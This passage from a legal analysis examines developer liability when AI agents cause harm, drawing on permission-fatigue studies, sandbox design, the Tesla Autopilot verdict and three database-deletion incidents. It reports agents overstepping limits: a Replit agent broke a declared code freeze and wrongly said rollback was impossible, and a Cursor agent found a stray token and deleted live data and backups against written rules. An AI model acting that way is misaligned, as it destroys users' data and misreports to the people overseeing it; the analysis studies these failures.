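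Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing requests defeats the purpose of the agent "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

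More than three-quarters of respondents to the same survey said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges. This is the best evidence for a developer arguing that users will stop at a serious warning. But self-reports are weaker evidence than behavior, and most of the paid testers approved the dangerous command when they faced one.

### Sandboxes and exposed agents

A sandbox reduces the number of permission requests because the agent can work freely inside fixed limits. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported that Claude Code's built-in sandbox had cut these requests by 84 percent, but gave no sample or method. A user who faces 16 requests a day instead of 100 would be more likely to read them.

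However, users had to switch that sandbox on. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced it, gave approval fatigue as a reason for sandboxing. In March 2026 Anthropic described sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the wider machine breaks the isolation. This helps explain why people skip the advice, and it makes skipping it look more like an ordinary response to a nuisance than recklessness.

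Anthropic chose always-on isolation for its office agent, Cowork, saying that people without technical training should not have to judge the commands an agent wants to run. The clinic's office manager has no such training. If the developer of the clinic's agent had sold it to offices with a sandbox they had to turn on themselves and many technical questions to answer, the clinic could cite Anthropic's reasoning against the developer.

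There are few direct counts of people who run agents without isolation. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53 percent of programmers said they restricted what their agents could access. The share using real isolation may be smaller, because restricting access can mean much less than using a sandbox.

*ASTELD* (2026), a proposed system for classifying agents, collects figures from internet scans for the open-source agent OpenClaw in late March 2026. The scans reported more than 500,000 installations reachable from the internet, over 30,000 of them with material security risks. The component that receives outside messages is supposed to be reachable only from the owner's machine. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to configuration mistakes, to people running the agent on rented servers, and to deliberate choice. These counts are second-hand and don't show what share of all installations was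 exposed. They also don't separate abandoned experiments from assistants with access to somebody's email.

Not all of this is the owners' fault. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorts reported OpenClaw security problems by type. Access problems, which include weak authentication and permissive defaults, made up 35.3 percent of the weaknesses, and exposure made up another 18.4 percent. The sample consists of reported problems, so it does not measure how often users run into them. In one report, a user who had connected the agent to Discord and Telegram complained that it started sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Anyone who received those messages had no chance to read OpenClaw's documentation, just as the web shop's owner had no chance to read the clinic's.

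### Terms that almost nobody opens

Sandbox advice in a contract or manual probably reaches fewer people than an on-screen request. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. The study recorded what people did, not what they remembered doing, but it would have missed anyone who read the license during installation. A hospital group with its own lawyers also reads more than a retail shopper does.

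Bakos and colleagues tested a common defense of standard terms, that a minority of careful buyers is enough to make sellers offer everyone fair terms. One or two readers in 1,000 are unlikely to have that effect. Courts enforce unread terms anyway, so this barely helps the clinic's contract claim. The finding matters more in tort, where a developer that put its only sandbox advice in the terms could hardly claim it expected users to see it.

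Hiding a warning can help a developer in places such as Florida, where the law bars a failure-to-warn claim by someone who never read the warning. A notice that nobody opens will defeat many such claims there. Some courts make an exception when the victim complains that the maker put the warning where people would not notice it.

Unread terms can also affect people after the harm. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019) ran four studies of contracts that involved fraud, reported in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*. They found that clauses consumers had ignored when signing had a significant, detrimental psychological effect on them once they discovered the deception. A disclaimer may therefore discourage a customer from complaining even if a court would refuse to enforce it.

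### Warnings that people obeyed

The best evidence that users do not ignore all warnings comes from web browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox had shown to people who shared usage data with the browsers' makers. The full-page warnings were about malicious software, phishing (sites that imitate others to steal passwords) or a failure to verify a site's identity (an SSL warning). The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

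| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users obeyed most of these warnings, but they ignored Chrome's SSL warning more than twice as often as Firefox's. Warning design was only part of the reason. Chrome blocked some important sites outright, so its SSL warnings more often concerned less important sites. Akhawe and Felt calculated that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. Firefox also saved users' decisions to trust a site and did not show them the warning again. The Firefox SSL figure comes from only 10,976 warnings, all in test versions of the browser.

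The study also gives developers little reason to assume that experts will heed their advice. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 34.8 percent of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9 percent for Windows users. The pattern did not hold for every warning, but it weakens the case for relying on programmers' skill when selling them a coding agent.

Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tested the effect of design in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). They assigned some users of Chrome's test releases to different versions of the warning and counted more than 4,000 displays of each. With the old warning, users turned back 30.9 percent of the time. Simpler wording in the old layout raised this to only 32.1 percent. It rose to 58.3 percent when the researchers also used a bright button for leaving the site and moved the link to continue behind another click. After Google released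 this version to everyone, the rate among ordinary users rose from 37 to 62 percent and was still 61 percent months later.

However, people did not understand the new warning much better. Asked to choose between two descriptions of the threat, 49.2 percent picked the right one, which is no better than guessing. The design worked mainly by steering users toward the safe choice. Such a warning would be good evidence that a developer took reasonable care, but weaker evidence that users assumed the risk, because many who clicked through may not have known the particular danger.

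The browser results also apply better to some agent warnings than to others. Most Chrome users saw at most one SSL warning a month, according to Felt and colleagues, whereas Anthropic writes that permission requests can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. A full-screen warning would resemble a browser warning if it appeared only when someone started an agent outside a sandbox or when the agent was about to delete a whole folder, but a permission request that users see dozens of times a day would not.

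### What a developer can foresee

A developer of agents would now struggle to convince a court that it could not have foreseen inattentive users. Anthropic writes that approval fatigue appeared within weeks, and it had described the problem publicly by October 2025. Such statements would show what Anthropic knew if it were sued, and what the industry could have known if a competitor were. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff prove a defect by citing an improvement the maker introduced after the accident, but that rule does not exclude usage data from before the accident.

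The numbers also affect how much a precaution is worth under Judge Hand's test. In the earlier example, the expected loss without a sandbox was $50 per installation. If permission requests stopped only the same share of accidents as the testers did of dangerous commands, the expected loss would fall to about $43. An automated check that worked as well as auto mode did in the experiment would reduce it to $5.50. A developer that relied on the requests alone would have left most of the risk in place, which would be contrary to Comment l if a safer design was feasible.

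When the clinic is the victim, the same data weaken the argument that its manager was careless, since most of the paid testers approved the dangerous command. But a common practice can still be negligent. Judge Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that tugboat owners were at fault for going to sea without working radios, although most of the trade did the same. A jury could decide that an office with medical records should have set up the sandbox regardless of what other users do.

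Safer defaults would also improve the developer's legal position, even though some users will turn them off. A jury can more easily call a manager careless for switching off a working sandbox, after a screen explained what the agent would then be able to delete, than for never setting one up. A manager who never set one up may not have understood the advice. If the developer could not reasonably make the sandbox a default, a similar on-screen warning, shown rarely and tested on real users, would be a much better defense than a paragraph in the documentation.

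A better warning helps the patient and the web shop's owner only if the office manager obeys it. Chrome's redesigned warning was successful by the field's standards, but users still clicked through it 38 percent of the time.

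## Tesla's Autopilot: a beta feature before juries

The fullest court record on a beta label concerns Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Autopilot controls the car's speed and keeps it in its lane, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla released the steering function, Autosteer, in October 2015 with a beta label. Since then, juries have heard claims from a driver, passengers, and the victims of a crash who were not in the Tesla and had not accepted any warning.

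### What Tesla told drivers

After the first known death in a car on Autopilot, in 2016, Tesla pointed out that drivers had to acknowledge the system was in public beta before switching it on. That July its chief executive, Elon Musk, explained the label in an essay, *Master Plan, Part Deux*. He wrote that Tesla tested every release thoroughly before customers received it, so Autopilot was not beta software in the normal sense. He said Tesla used the word to make drivers less complacent and to signal that the system would keep improving. He promised to drop the label once Autopilot was about ten times safer than the average American vehicle.

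On this account, the label was a usage warning for a product that Tesla considered ready for the road. AI vendors, by contrast, use preview labels to tell customers that the software is unfinished and to give them weaker contract terms.

The owner's manual was more specific, warning that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver", and that ignoring this could cause serious injury or death. Each time a driver switched Autosteer on, the screen displayed a reminder to hold the wheel and be ready to take over. But the car let drivers use Autosteer on other roads. A driver who ignored too many reminders got a "strikeout", which switched Autopilot off until the driver put the car in Park and then back in Drive.

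### The crash in Key Largo

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The manual did not allow Autopilot on that kind of road, which was rural, unlit and two-lane. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62, which overrode the cruise control while the car kept steering. Beth Bloom, the federal judge who heard the victims' lawsuit against Tesla, set out these facts in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

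McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and did not brake. It ran through a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was seriously injured.

McGee told the emergency operator that he had not been looking. He later testified that he had known reacting to stop signs was his job, not the car's. He had received 23 strikeouts in three months of owning the car, and another warning-related shutdown earlier on that trip. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

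The victims sued McGee separately and he settled, according to Fortune (2025). That left Tesla as the only defendant in *Benavides v. Tesla*, which went to trial in a Miami federal court in July 2025.

### Defective design and failure to warn

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, a measure called geofencing. They also argued that Tesla should have monitored drivers' attention with something better than a sensor for hands on the wheel, and that the car should have warned the driver or braked for the obstacles it had detected.

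In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that of more than 70 models on sale in 2019 with driver assistance, only one, a Cadillac, used geofencing, and only four used a camera to monitor the driver. It also argued that no car then on sale would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs' experts had conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed even without Autopilot. But Judge Bloom held that a crash can have more than one legal cause, and that a jury could find that Autopilot's design had encouraged McGee to stop paying attention.

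On the failure-to-warn claim, Tesla argued that every driver knows it is dangerous not to watch the road. Judge Bloom asked instead whether it was obvious that a driver could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she left that question to the jury. McGee had described the system as a copilot. He knew he was responsible for the car but believed it would stop for a parked vehicle. A notice that makes the user responsible for an agent's actions allows the same misunderstanding, because it does not explain what the agent may fail to do.

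Judge Bloom also found that the messages on the car's screen were closer to instructions than warnings. Florida law requires a warning to make the danger apparent, but the screen only showed drivers an instruction to hold the wheel, not what could happen if they didn't. By that test, "Run this agent in a sandbox" is also an instruction unless the developer adds that the agent may delete files or break into other systems.

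The manual described the danger, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, not reading a warning usually defeats a claim about its wording. Judge Bloom applied an exception because the manual was available only electronically and an expert had testified that drivers would find its warnings hard to reach. A jury could therefore blame Tesla for McGee's failure to read them. The bystanders could rely on this claim because Florida courts allow people to sue a maker for failing to warn a user whose conduct then injured them.

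The beta label played only a small part in the case. The plaintiffs raised it, arguing that Tesla had not adequately warned McGee that Autopilot was still in beta. Their engineering expert, Alan Moore, also wanted to testify that providing beta software was itself a design defect, but Judge Bloom excluded that opinion. Another plaintiffs' expert, Mary Cummings, admitted that she had no study showing that the beta message or the name "Autopilot" confused users. The verdict therefore gives little support to a claim that releasing a beta is a defect, and much more to a claim that a developer left out a particular safeguard.

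### Marketing that contradicted the warnings

A Tesla commercial from before McGee bought his car included the line "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." Tesla had staged parts of the commercial, and one car crashed during filming. In October 2016 Musk insisted that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. Two days before the Key Largo crash, he suggested that Tesla might need to check for hands on the wheel for only about six more months.

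There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk. He had probably watched videos online, including one of Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel. The marketing was still relevant because the jury had to consider what an ordinary consumer would expect from the car. Judge Bloom therefore admitted Musk's general statements about Autopilot, but not those that concerned only future self-driving cars. Tesla complains that the plaintiffs' lawyers repeatedly violated that ruling.

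Some of the marketing evidence favored Tesla. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 percent) thought the car could drive itself. But a maker selling hundreds of thousands of cars could foresee that many drivers would make this mistake.

The plaintiffs also lost a claim for negligent misrepresentation, because Florida law requires the person suing to have relied on the false statement. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defense side, adds that Tesla owed the bystanders no direct duty for this kind of claim. Buyers face a similar issue in a class action over Tesla's "self-driving" promises. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports Tesla's argument that there is no proof that all the buyers saw the statement on its website.

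An advertisement promising that an AI agent can work unattended could weaken a warning to supervise the agent, even if the user never saw the advertisement. A stranger could not sue over the false promise alone, but could use it to argue that the developer should have expected users to trust the agent too much.

### How the jury reached $243 million

On August 1, 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. Florida juries can assign fault to someone who is not on trial. They set the compensation at $59 million for the death and $70 million for Angulo's injuries, a total of $129 million. Tesla's share was:

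33% × $129 million = $42.57 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of $242.57 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

The other 67 percent of the compensation came to $86.43 million. The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) reported that McGee would not pay it because he was not a defendant. Whatever he had paid in his own settlement, the victims could not collect the rest from Tesla, because Florida holds each party liable only for its own share of the fault. Under joint and several liability, which applies in the European Union, Tesla could have had to pay the full $129 million.

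This gave Tesla a strong reason to stress the warnings McGee had ignored, even though the bystanders had never seen them. Each percentage point of fault that the jury assigned to McGee instead of Tesla saved Tesla $1.29 million.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that a driver who was 67 percent at fault would collect nothing in most states. Florida adopted that rule in 2023, but it did not apply to the 2019 crash. If McGee crashed in Florida today and sued Tesla over his own injuries, he would collect nothing, even if a jury again found Tesla 33 percent at fault.

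### Punitive damages and the appeal

The $200 million in punitive damages made up more than four-fifths of the judgment. To win punitive damages under Florida law, the plaintiffs needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that the jury deliberated for about seven hours. The judge told jurors to consider Tesla's knowledge of the danger and its financial resources, but not to award an amount that would destroy the company. The punitive award was about 0.02 percent of Tesla's estimated value of $1 trillion (Hanson Bridgett incorrectly gives 0.0002 percent).

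Judge Bloom had allowed the jury to consider punitive damages mainly because of what Tesla knew. After the fatal crash in 2016, federal accident investigators had recommended that carmakers limit systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. There was evidence that Tesla could have done this on Card Sound Road and chose not to. The manual made that choice harder to defend because it showed that Tesla knew where drivers should not use Autosteer.

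But the same kind of warning had helped Tesla a few months earlier. In *Tesla v. Banner* (February 2025), about another fatal Autopilot crash, a Florida appeals court refused to let the plaintiff seek punitive damages. It found that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. Judge Bloom considered the evidence of Tesla's knowledge stronger in *Benavides*. Tesla argues that the evidence in the two cases was practically the same. It adds that by the end of the *Benavides* trial she had ruled out its marketing and its handling of the crash data as grounds for punitive damages, leaving only its development of Autopilot and its response to earlier accidents.

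Tesla also disputes the amount of punitive damages. A Florida statute generally limits them to three times the compensation. Tesla applies the limit to its own share of the compensation, which gives $127.71 million. If the limit applied to the jury's whole compensation figure, it would be $387 million and the award would stand. Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* describes a similar disagreement over the two sides' pretrial agreement on damages. Finally, Tesla argues that the Constitution allows no more in punitive damages than in compensation. The table shows what each result would cost Tesla if its share of the compensation stayed the same.

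| Result on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Award stands | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Three times Tesla's share of compensation | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share of compensation | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.57 million |

In February 2026 Judge Bloom rejected Tesla's motion, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in a federal appeals court. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that they asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the cap on punitive damages, three times compensation.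 They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of fault, because *Banner* is a Florida court's decision on Florida law, and federal courts normally follow such decisions. Even if the punitive award were overturned, Tesla would still owe $42.57 million to people who never received the warnings it gave its customer.

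### Two California juries that sided with Tesla

Tesla won two trials in California in 2023. In one, Justine Hsu sought more than $3 million after a Model S she was driving on Autopilot in 2019 swerved into the median of a city street and the airbag broke her jaw. Tesla replied that the manual advised against using Autopilot on city streets. A Los Angeles jury awarded her nothing that April, and jurors told Reuters afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned that the car did not drive itself.

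The other trial concerned Micah Lee, who died in 2019 when his Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles and hit a palm tree. His estate and two badly injured passengers claimed that Autopilot had suddenly steered the car off the road. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. In October 2023 the jury found, by nine votes to three, that the car had no manufacturing defect.

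| Trial | Who sued | Warning | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu, April 2023 | Driver | Manual advised against city streets | Driver used Autopilot on a city street | Nothing from Tesla |
| Lee, October 2023 | Driver's estate and two passengers | Not the main issue | Driver had drunk alcohol; use of Autopilot disputed | Nothing from Tesla |
| Benavides, August 2025 | Bystander and a dead bystander's family | Manual unread; screen did not state the danger | Autopilot on; driver's misuse recorded | Tesla 33% at fault |

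Hsu's case fits the pattern for users, since Tesla had warned her and the jury held her to the warning. The Lee case fits less well. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* calls *Benavides* the first of these cases with a third-party victim, but Lee's passengers had not been driving either, and they still lost.

The passengers' main difficulty was proving that their particular car had malfunctioned, while Tesla disputed that Autopilot was on. The *Benavides* plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was dangerous even when it worked as Tesla intended, and Judge Bloom dismissed their manufacturing claim before trial. They could also cite a federal safety agency's conclusion, published after both California verdicts, that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. A stranger harmed by an agent would probably do better to criticize a missing safeguard,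 as the *Benavides* plaintiffs did, than to try to prove that the software had malfunctioned.

Three trials are too few to show how juries usually treat such warnings. Fortune notes that Tesla's crash suits often end in dismissal or settlement, so these three are not a representative sample either.

### Later settlements and the name "Autopilot"

Tesla has continued to settle cases since the Miami verdict. In September 2026 it settled a suit over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine, killing the driver and injuring his brother. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the terms are confidential. The judge had earlier allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed and described the name "Autopilot" as misleading. The article attributes the settlement to that ruling, but the $243 million judgment may have been reason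 enough. The article also mentions a June 2026 settlement over a pedestrian's death involving Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving feature.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles had argued since 2022 that Tesla's disclaimers about supervision contradicted the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and did not correct the false impression the names gave. In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's use of these names in marketing was deceptive. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state, but the department gave the company time to comply. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid a suspension.

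That decision concerned advertising, so it did not make Tesla liable for any crash. But it shows that small print can fail to correct a misleading product name. An AI company would have a similar problem if it sold an "autonomous employee" and told customers in the documentation to check all of the product's work.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

A sandbox resembles geofencing. Tesla's manual specified where drivers should use Autosteer, but the car let them use it elsewhere. Similarly, the clinic's developer recommended a sandbox but let the agent run without one. Agent developers may have a weaker defense than Tesla on this point, because several AI companies already ship agents with a sandbox turned on, whereas Tesla could say that only one carmaker used geofencing in 2019.

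Developers collect data on how people use their agents, much as Tesla recorded McGee's strikeouts. If a developer could see that a customer had repeatedly switched off the safeguards, its lawyers could still blame the customer, but they would also have to explain why the developer had kept the agent running unchanged.

The largest difference is the harm. Tesla describes the whole $129 million as noneconomic damages, which compensate for suffering and loss of companionship, not for bills or lost income. The clinic's patient could claim such damages, but the owner of the web shop could not, and the economic loss rule might also bar a claim for the lost sales. The standard for punitive damages would also be harder to meet. In cases against carmakers, Florida courts require a reckless disregard for human life, and few agents that delete files or take down websites put anyone's life at risk.

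A car is also plainly a product, so the plaintiffs did not have to argue that Tesla had supplied a product rather than a service. And the law required McGee to watch the road whatever Tesla told him. The clinic's office manager holds no license to operate an agent, and no comparable law required the manager to watch it work. McGee could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up, whereas an agent may delete a folder before anyone can stop it. A jury might therefore blame the manager less than the Miami jury blamed McGee, which would leave the developer with a larger share.

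## Coding agents that deleted databases: would sandbox advice protect the developer?

The clinic's loss is invented, but coding agents deleted real databases in three well-documented incidents from 2025 and 2026. In each, people who work in software gave an agent access to live business data and lost that data, at least for a while. None of the published accounts reports a court ruling, so the legal outcomes below come from applying the ordinary rules to the facts. The accounts also don't mention a preview label on any of the agents, so the incidents are a better test of usage warnings than of labels. The host, the company that stores the data, is another possible defendant in these cases.

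### Replit and Jason Lemkin

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days building an app with Replit, which hosts apps and offers an agent that writes them from plain-language requests. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had warned the agent about it eleven times in capital letters. The agent ran a database command anyway after it found what looked like an empty database.

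Replit's design made this possible. Replit used one database for previews, testing and live use, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, so Lemkin gave the agent access to live data just by working on his app. SaaStr writes that it had never imagined the databases were the same, and that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's quick-start documentation promised users that a rollback would also undo changes to the database, according to The Stack.

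The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it restored the data. The app was a demo, though it contained real records, and Lemkin put his loss at about 100 hours of work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted the blame. Fortune quotes him as saying of the deletion, "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund. Within days Replit began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, a safeguard that was in beta at first.

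### Alexey Grigorev's course platform

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering. On February 26, 2026, he was using Claude Code to set up a second website. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what it has created.

The agent recommended a separate Terraform setup for the new site. Grigorev refused because sharing one setup would save $5 to $10 a month. He had also turned off permission requests, as he explains in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. The state file was still on his old laptop, so Terraform found no record of his existing servers and began to create duplicates. Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates, leave the live system alone, and show him a list first.

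Grigorev then copied the old state file across, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder without his noticing. The agent then proposed running "terraform destroy", which deletes everything listed in the state file. He thought this sensible and let it run. The command deleted the live database, which held two and a half years of students' work. His host, Amazon Web Services (AWS), deleted the automatic backups along with the database.

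AWS restored everything in 24 hours from a copy that Grigorev could not see. He had to buy a support plan that added about 10 percent to his bill. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (written as alexeyondata), he concluded, "This incident was my fault". He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

### PocketOS, Cursor and Railway

Jer Crane's company PocketOS makes reservation software for car rental firms. On April 24, 2026, it was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and had chosen Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the service when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and searched for a token, a digital key for giving commands to the hosting company, Railway. It found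 one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

PocketOS had given the agent written rules not to take destructive actions unless asked. Crane's team had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. On its *Backups* page, Railway told customers that backups let them recover everything in a volume. Crane found that Railway also warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, though he considers that warning buried.

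Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had the widest access Railway offers. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, which Crane denies, but admits that Railway's process did not make the choice obvious. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but those who deleted one through the API, the interface that programs use, did not.

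The choice of token may have mattered less than the two sides suggest. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, tried the process and found that even the narrowest token could do anything within one environment. So a token for managing the live service's web addresses could still have deleted the live database.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from its customers, which had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data and added the 48-hour window to its API.

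Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and wrote that he had contacted lawyers. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that a Railway spokeswoman blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token. The article quotes no response from Cursor or Anthropic.

### Whether the advice was specific and the users saw it

Cursor's warnings came closest to sandbox advice among the developers in these cases. In October 2025 Cursor recommended that users review every command before the agent ran it. Users could allowlist commands for the agent to run without asking, but Cursor wrote that it did not consider the allowlist a security control. By May 2026 Cursor was telling users never to choose "Run Everything", a mode with no safety checks.

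This advice is more specific about settings than about the danger. A reader would learn that the agent might run a harmful command, but not that it might search unrelated files for a key and use it on a live service during a test. Under Judge Bloom's test in the Tesla case, the advice would probably count more as an instruction than as a warning.

It is also unclear whether PocketOS ignored the advice. By default, Cursor asked before running terminal commands, and Crane does not explain in his post why nobody stopped this one. His team may have loosened the settings, somebody may have approved the command, or the approval check may have failed. The Daily WTF assumes that the team had turned protections off. A court would want to see the settings and the log before finding PocketOS at fault for ignoring a warning.

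Grigorev received the clearest warning of the three. While he was deciding what to do, the agent itself recommended on screen a separate setup for his project, and he understood the advice and rejected it. This is strong evidence that he was careless, but weaker evidence that he assumed the risk, because he did not know that the agent had swapped the state file.

Lemkin had no comparable warning. Nothing in his account suggests that Replit had told him the agent was working on his live database.

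### Whether a safer default was feasible

A sandbox would have helped in only one of these incidents. The PocketOS agent deleted the data with a terminal command sent over the internet, which a sandbox without network access would have blocked. Grigorev's agent needed access to AWS to do its job, so isolating his laptop would not have protected a cloud database. He needed to keep the live system's credentials away from the agent. Lemkin's agent already ran on Replit's servers, in the same environment as the database, and only Replit could separate the agent from the database.

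Cursor had a suitable sandbox well before April 2026. In *Agent Sandboxing*, Cursor announced an optional sandbox for individual customers on Macs that ran commands automatically but without network access. In February 2026 it described versions for macOS, Linux and Windows, built "to reduce interruptions while improving security". A company that describes a safeguard as both safer and more convenient would struggle to argue that making it the default was too burdensome.

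Cursor could still reply that many tasks need the network, but a developer can keep the exceptions narrow. Zed, a competing editor, now asks the user before the agent leaves its sandbox, and the user can allow a single website or action. A request to contact Railway during a test might have prompted someone at PocketOS to check what the agent was doing.

Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to software documentation, recorded on June 23 that Cursor had made a mode called Auto-review the default. In that mode, Cursor runs commands in a sandbox when possible and has an automated classifier check the rest. Because this change came after the accident, evidence of it is generally not admissible to prove a defect, but federal courts may admit it if the maker disputes that the safer design was feasible. This rule does not bar evidence of the optional sandbox that Cursor offered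 before the accident.

The case against Railway's design is simpler, because its website already had the 48-hour window that its API lacked. Suppose that keeping a deleted volume for two more days costs $1, and that one API deletion in 10,000 is a mistake that costs the customer $300,000. The expected loss is $30 per deletion, so under Judge Hand's test a careful host would keep the volume. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the company added the window to its API about a week after the incident, which suggests that the change was not difficult.

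### Whether the developer could foresee that users would ignore the advice

Inattention is easy to foresee, given the measurements of how often users approve requests without reading them. Cursor also knew that users were misusing allowlists, a control that its documentation described as unreliable. When it introduced the sandbox, it explained that users were allowlisting overly broad commands, which gave the agent more access than they intended.

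Crane also lists earlier failures. In December 2025, he writes, a Cursor employee acknowledged a "critical bug" in a mode meant to stop the agent from making changes, after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands. Reports like these help a plaintiff show that the developer knew instructions might not stop its agent. The Daily WTF uses the same list against Crane, arguing that the dangers were so well known that it was foolish to use the agent without strict supervision. A jury could accept both points, since the developer and the user can both be at fault for ignoring a known danger.

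Railway apparently had notice as well. A customer asked for help in a support forum thread, *Postgress volume lost*, with a volume deleted through the API on April 13, 2026, eleven days before PocketOS lost its data. An employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the API documentation warned of this. The reply is evidence that the warning was clear, but also that the deletion had surprised a customer despite it.

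### Whether the user was careless

Grigorev was careless by his own account. He teaches Terraform, and by his figures the precaution he refused would have cost at most $10 a month. A jury would probably put most of the fault on him, though it might assign some to AWS for deleting the backups along with the database.

The PocketOS case is more evenly balanced. The company left a powerful token in a file the agent could read, and it had no recent backup outside Railway. The Daily WTF considers both basic failures. In Crane's favor, Railway concedes that its process led customers toward tokens with too much access. Crane had also told the agent not to do what it did, although he now argues that written rules are only advice to a model.

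Lemkin looks the least careless. Replit sold its service to people who could not be expected to inspect a database configuration, and he gave the agent clear orders. But a defendant would point out that he kept working with the agent after it had broken the freeze more than once, and that he had put real records into a demo.

### The best argument on each side

A developer would stress that its user was a professional. Software engineers know what a live database is and why tests should not touch it. Snowflake, a data company, already uses language that would suit this defense. It calls its agent's ability to run commands "an inherent property of the product, not a defect", and describes switching off approvals as an "informed opt-in". Some states also excuse a maker from warning trained users about dangers they should already know. California's supreme court did so in *Johnson v. American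 Standard* (2008), which concerned a certified air-conditioning technician who had inhaled a toxic gas. This argument is strongest against someone like Grigorev, who knew the tool and turned down a safer option.

The plaintiff would answer that the advice proves the developer knew of the danger. Cursor warned users never to choose "Run Everything", but it built that mode and continued to ship it. In documentation online in August 2026, Cursor concedes that agents with automatic approval "might run destructive commands without your knowledge". If the developer knew this and had a working sandbox, then under Comment l to the Restatement it should have provided the sandbox and not just a warning.

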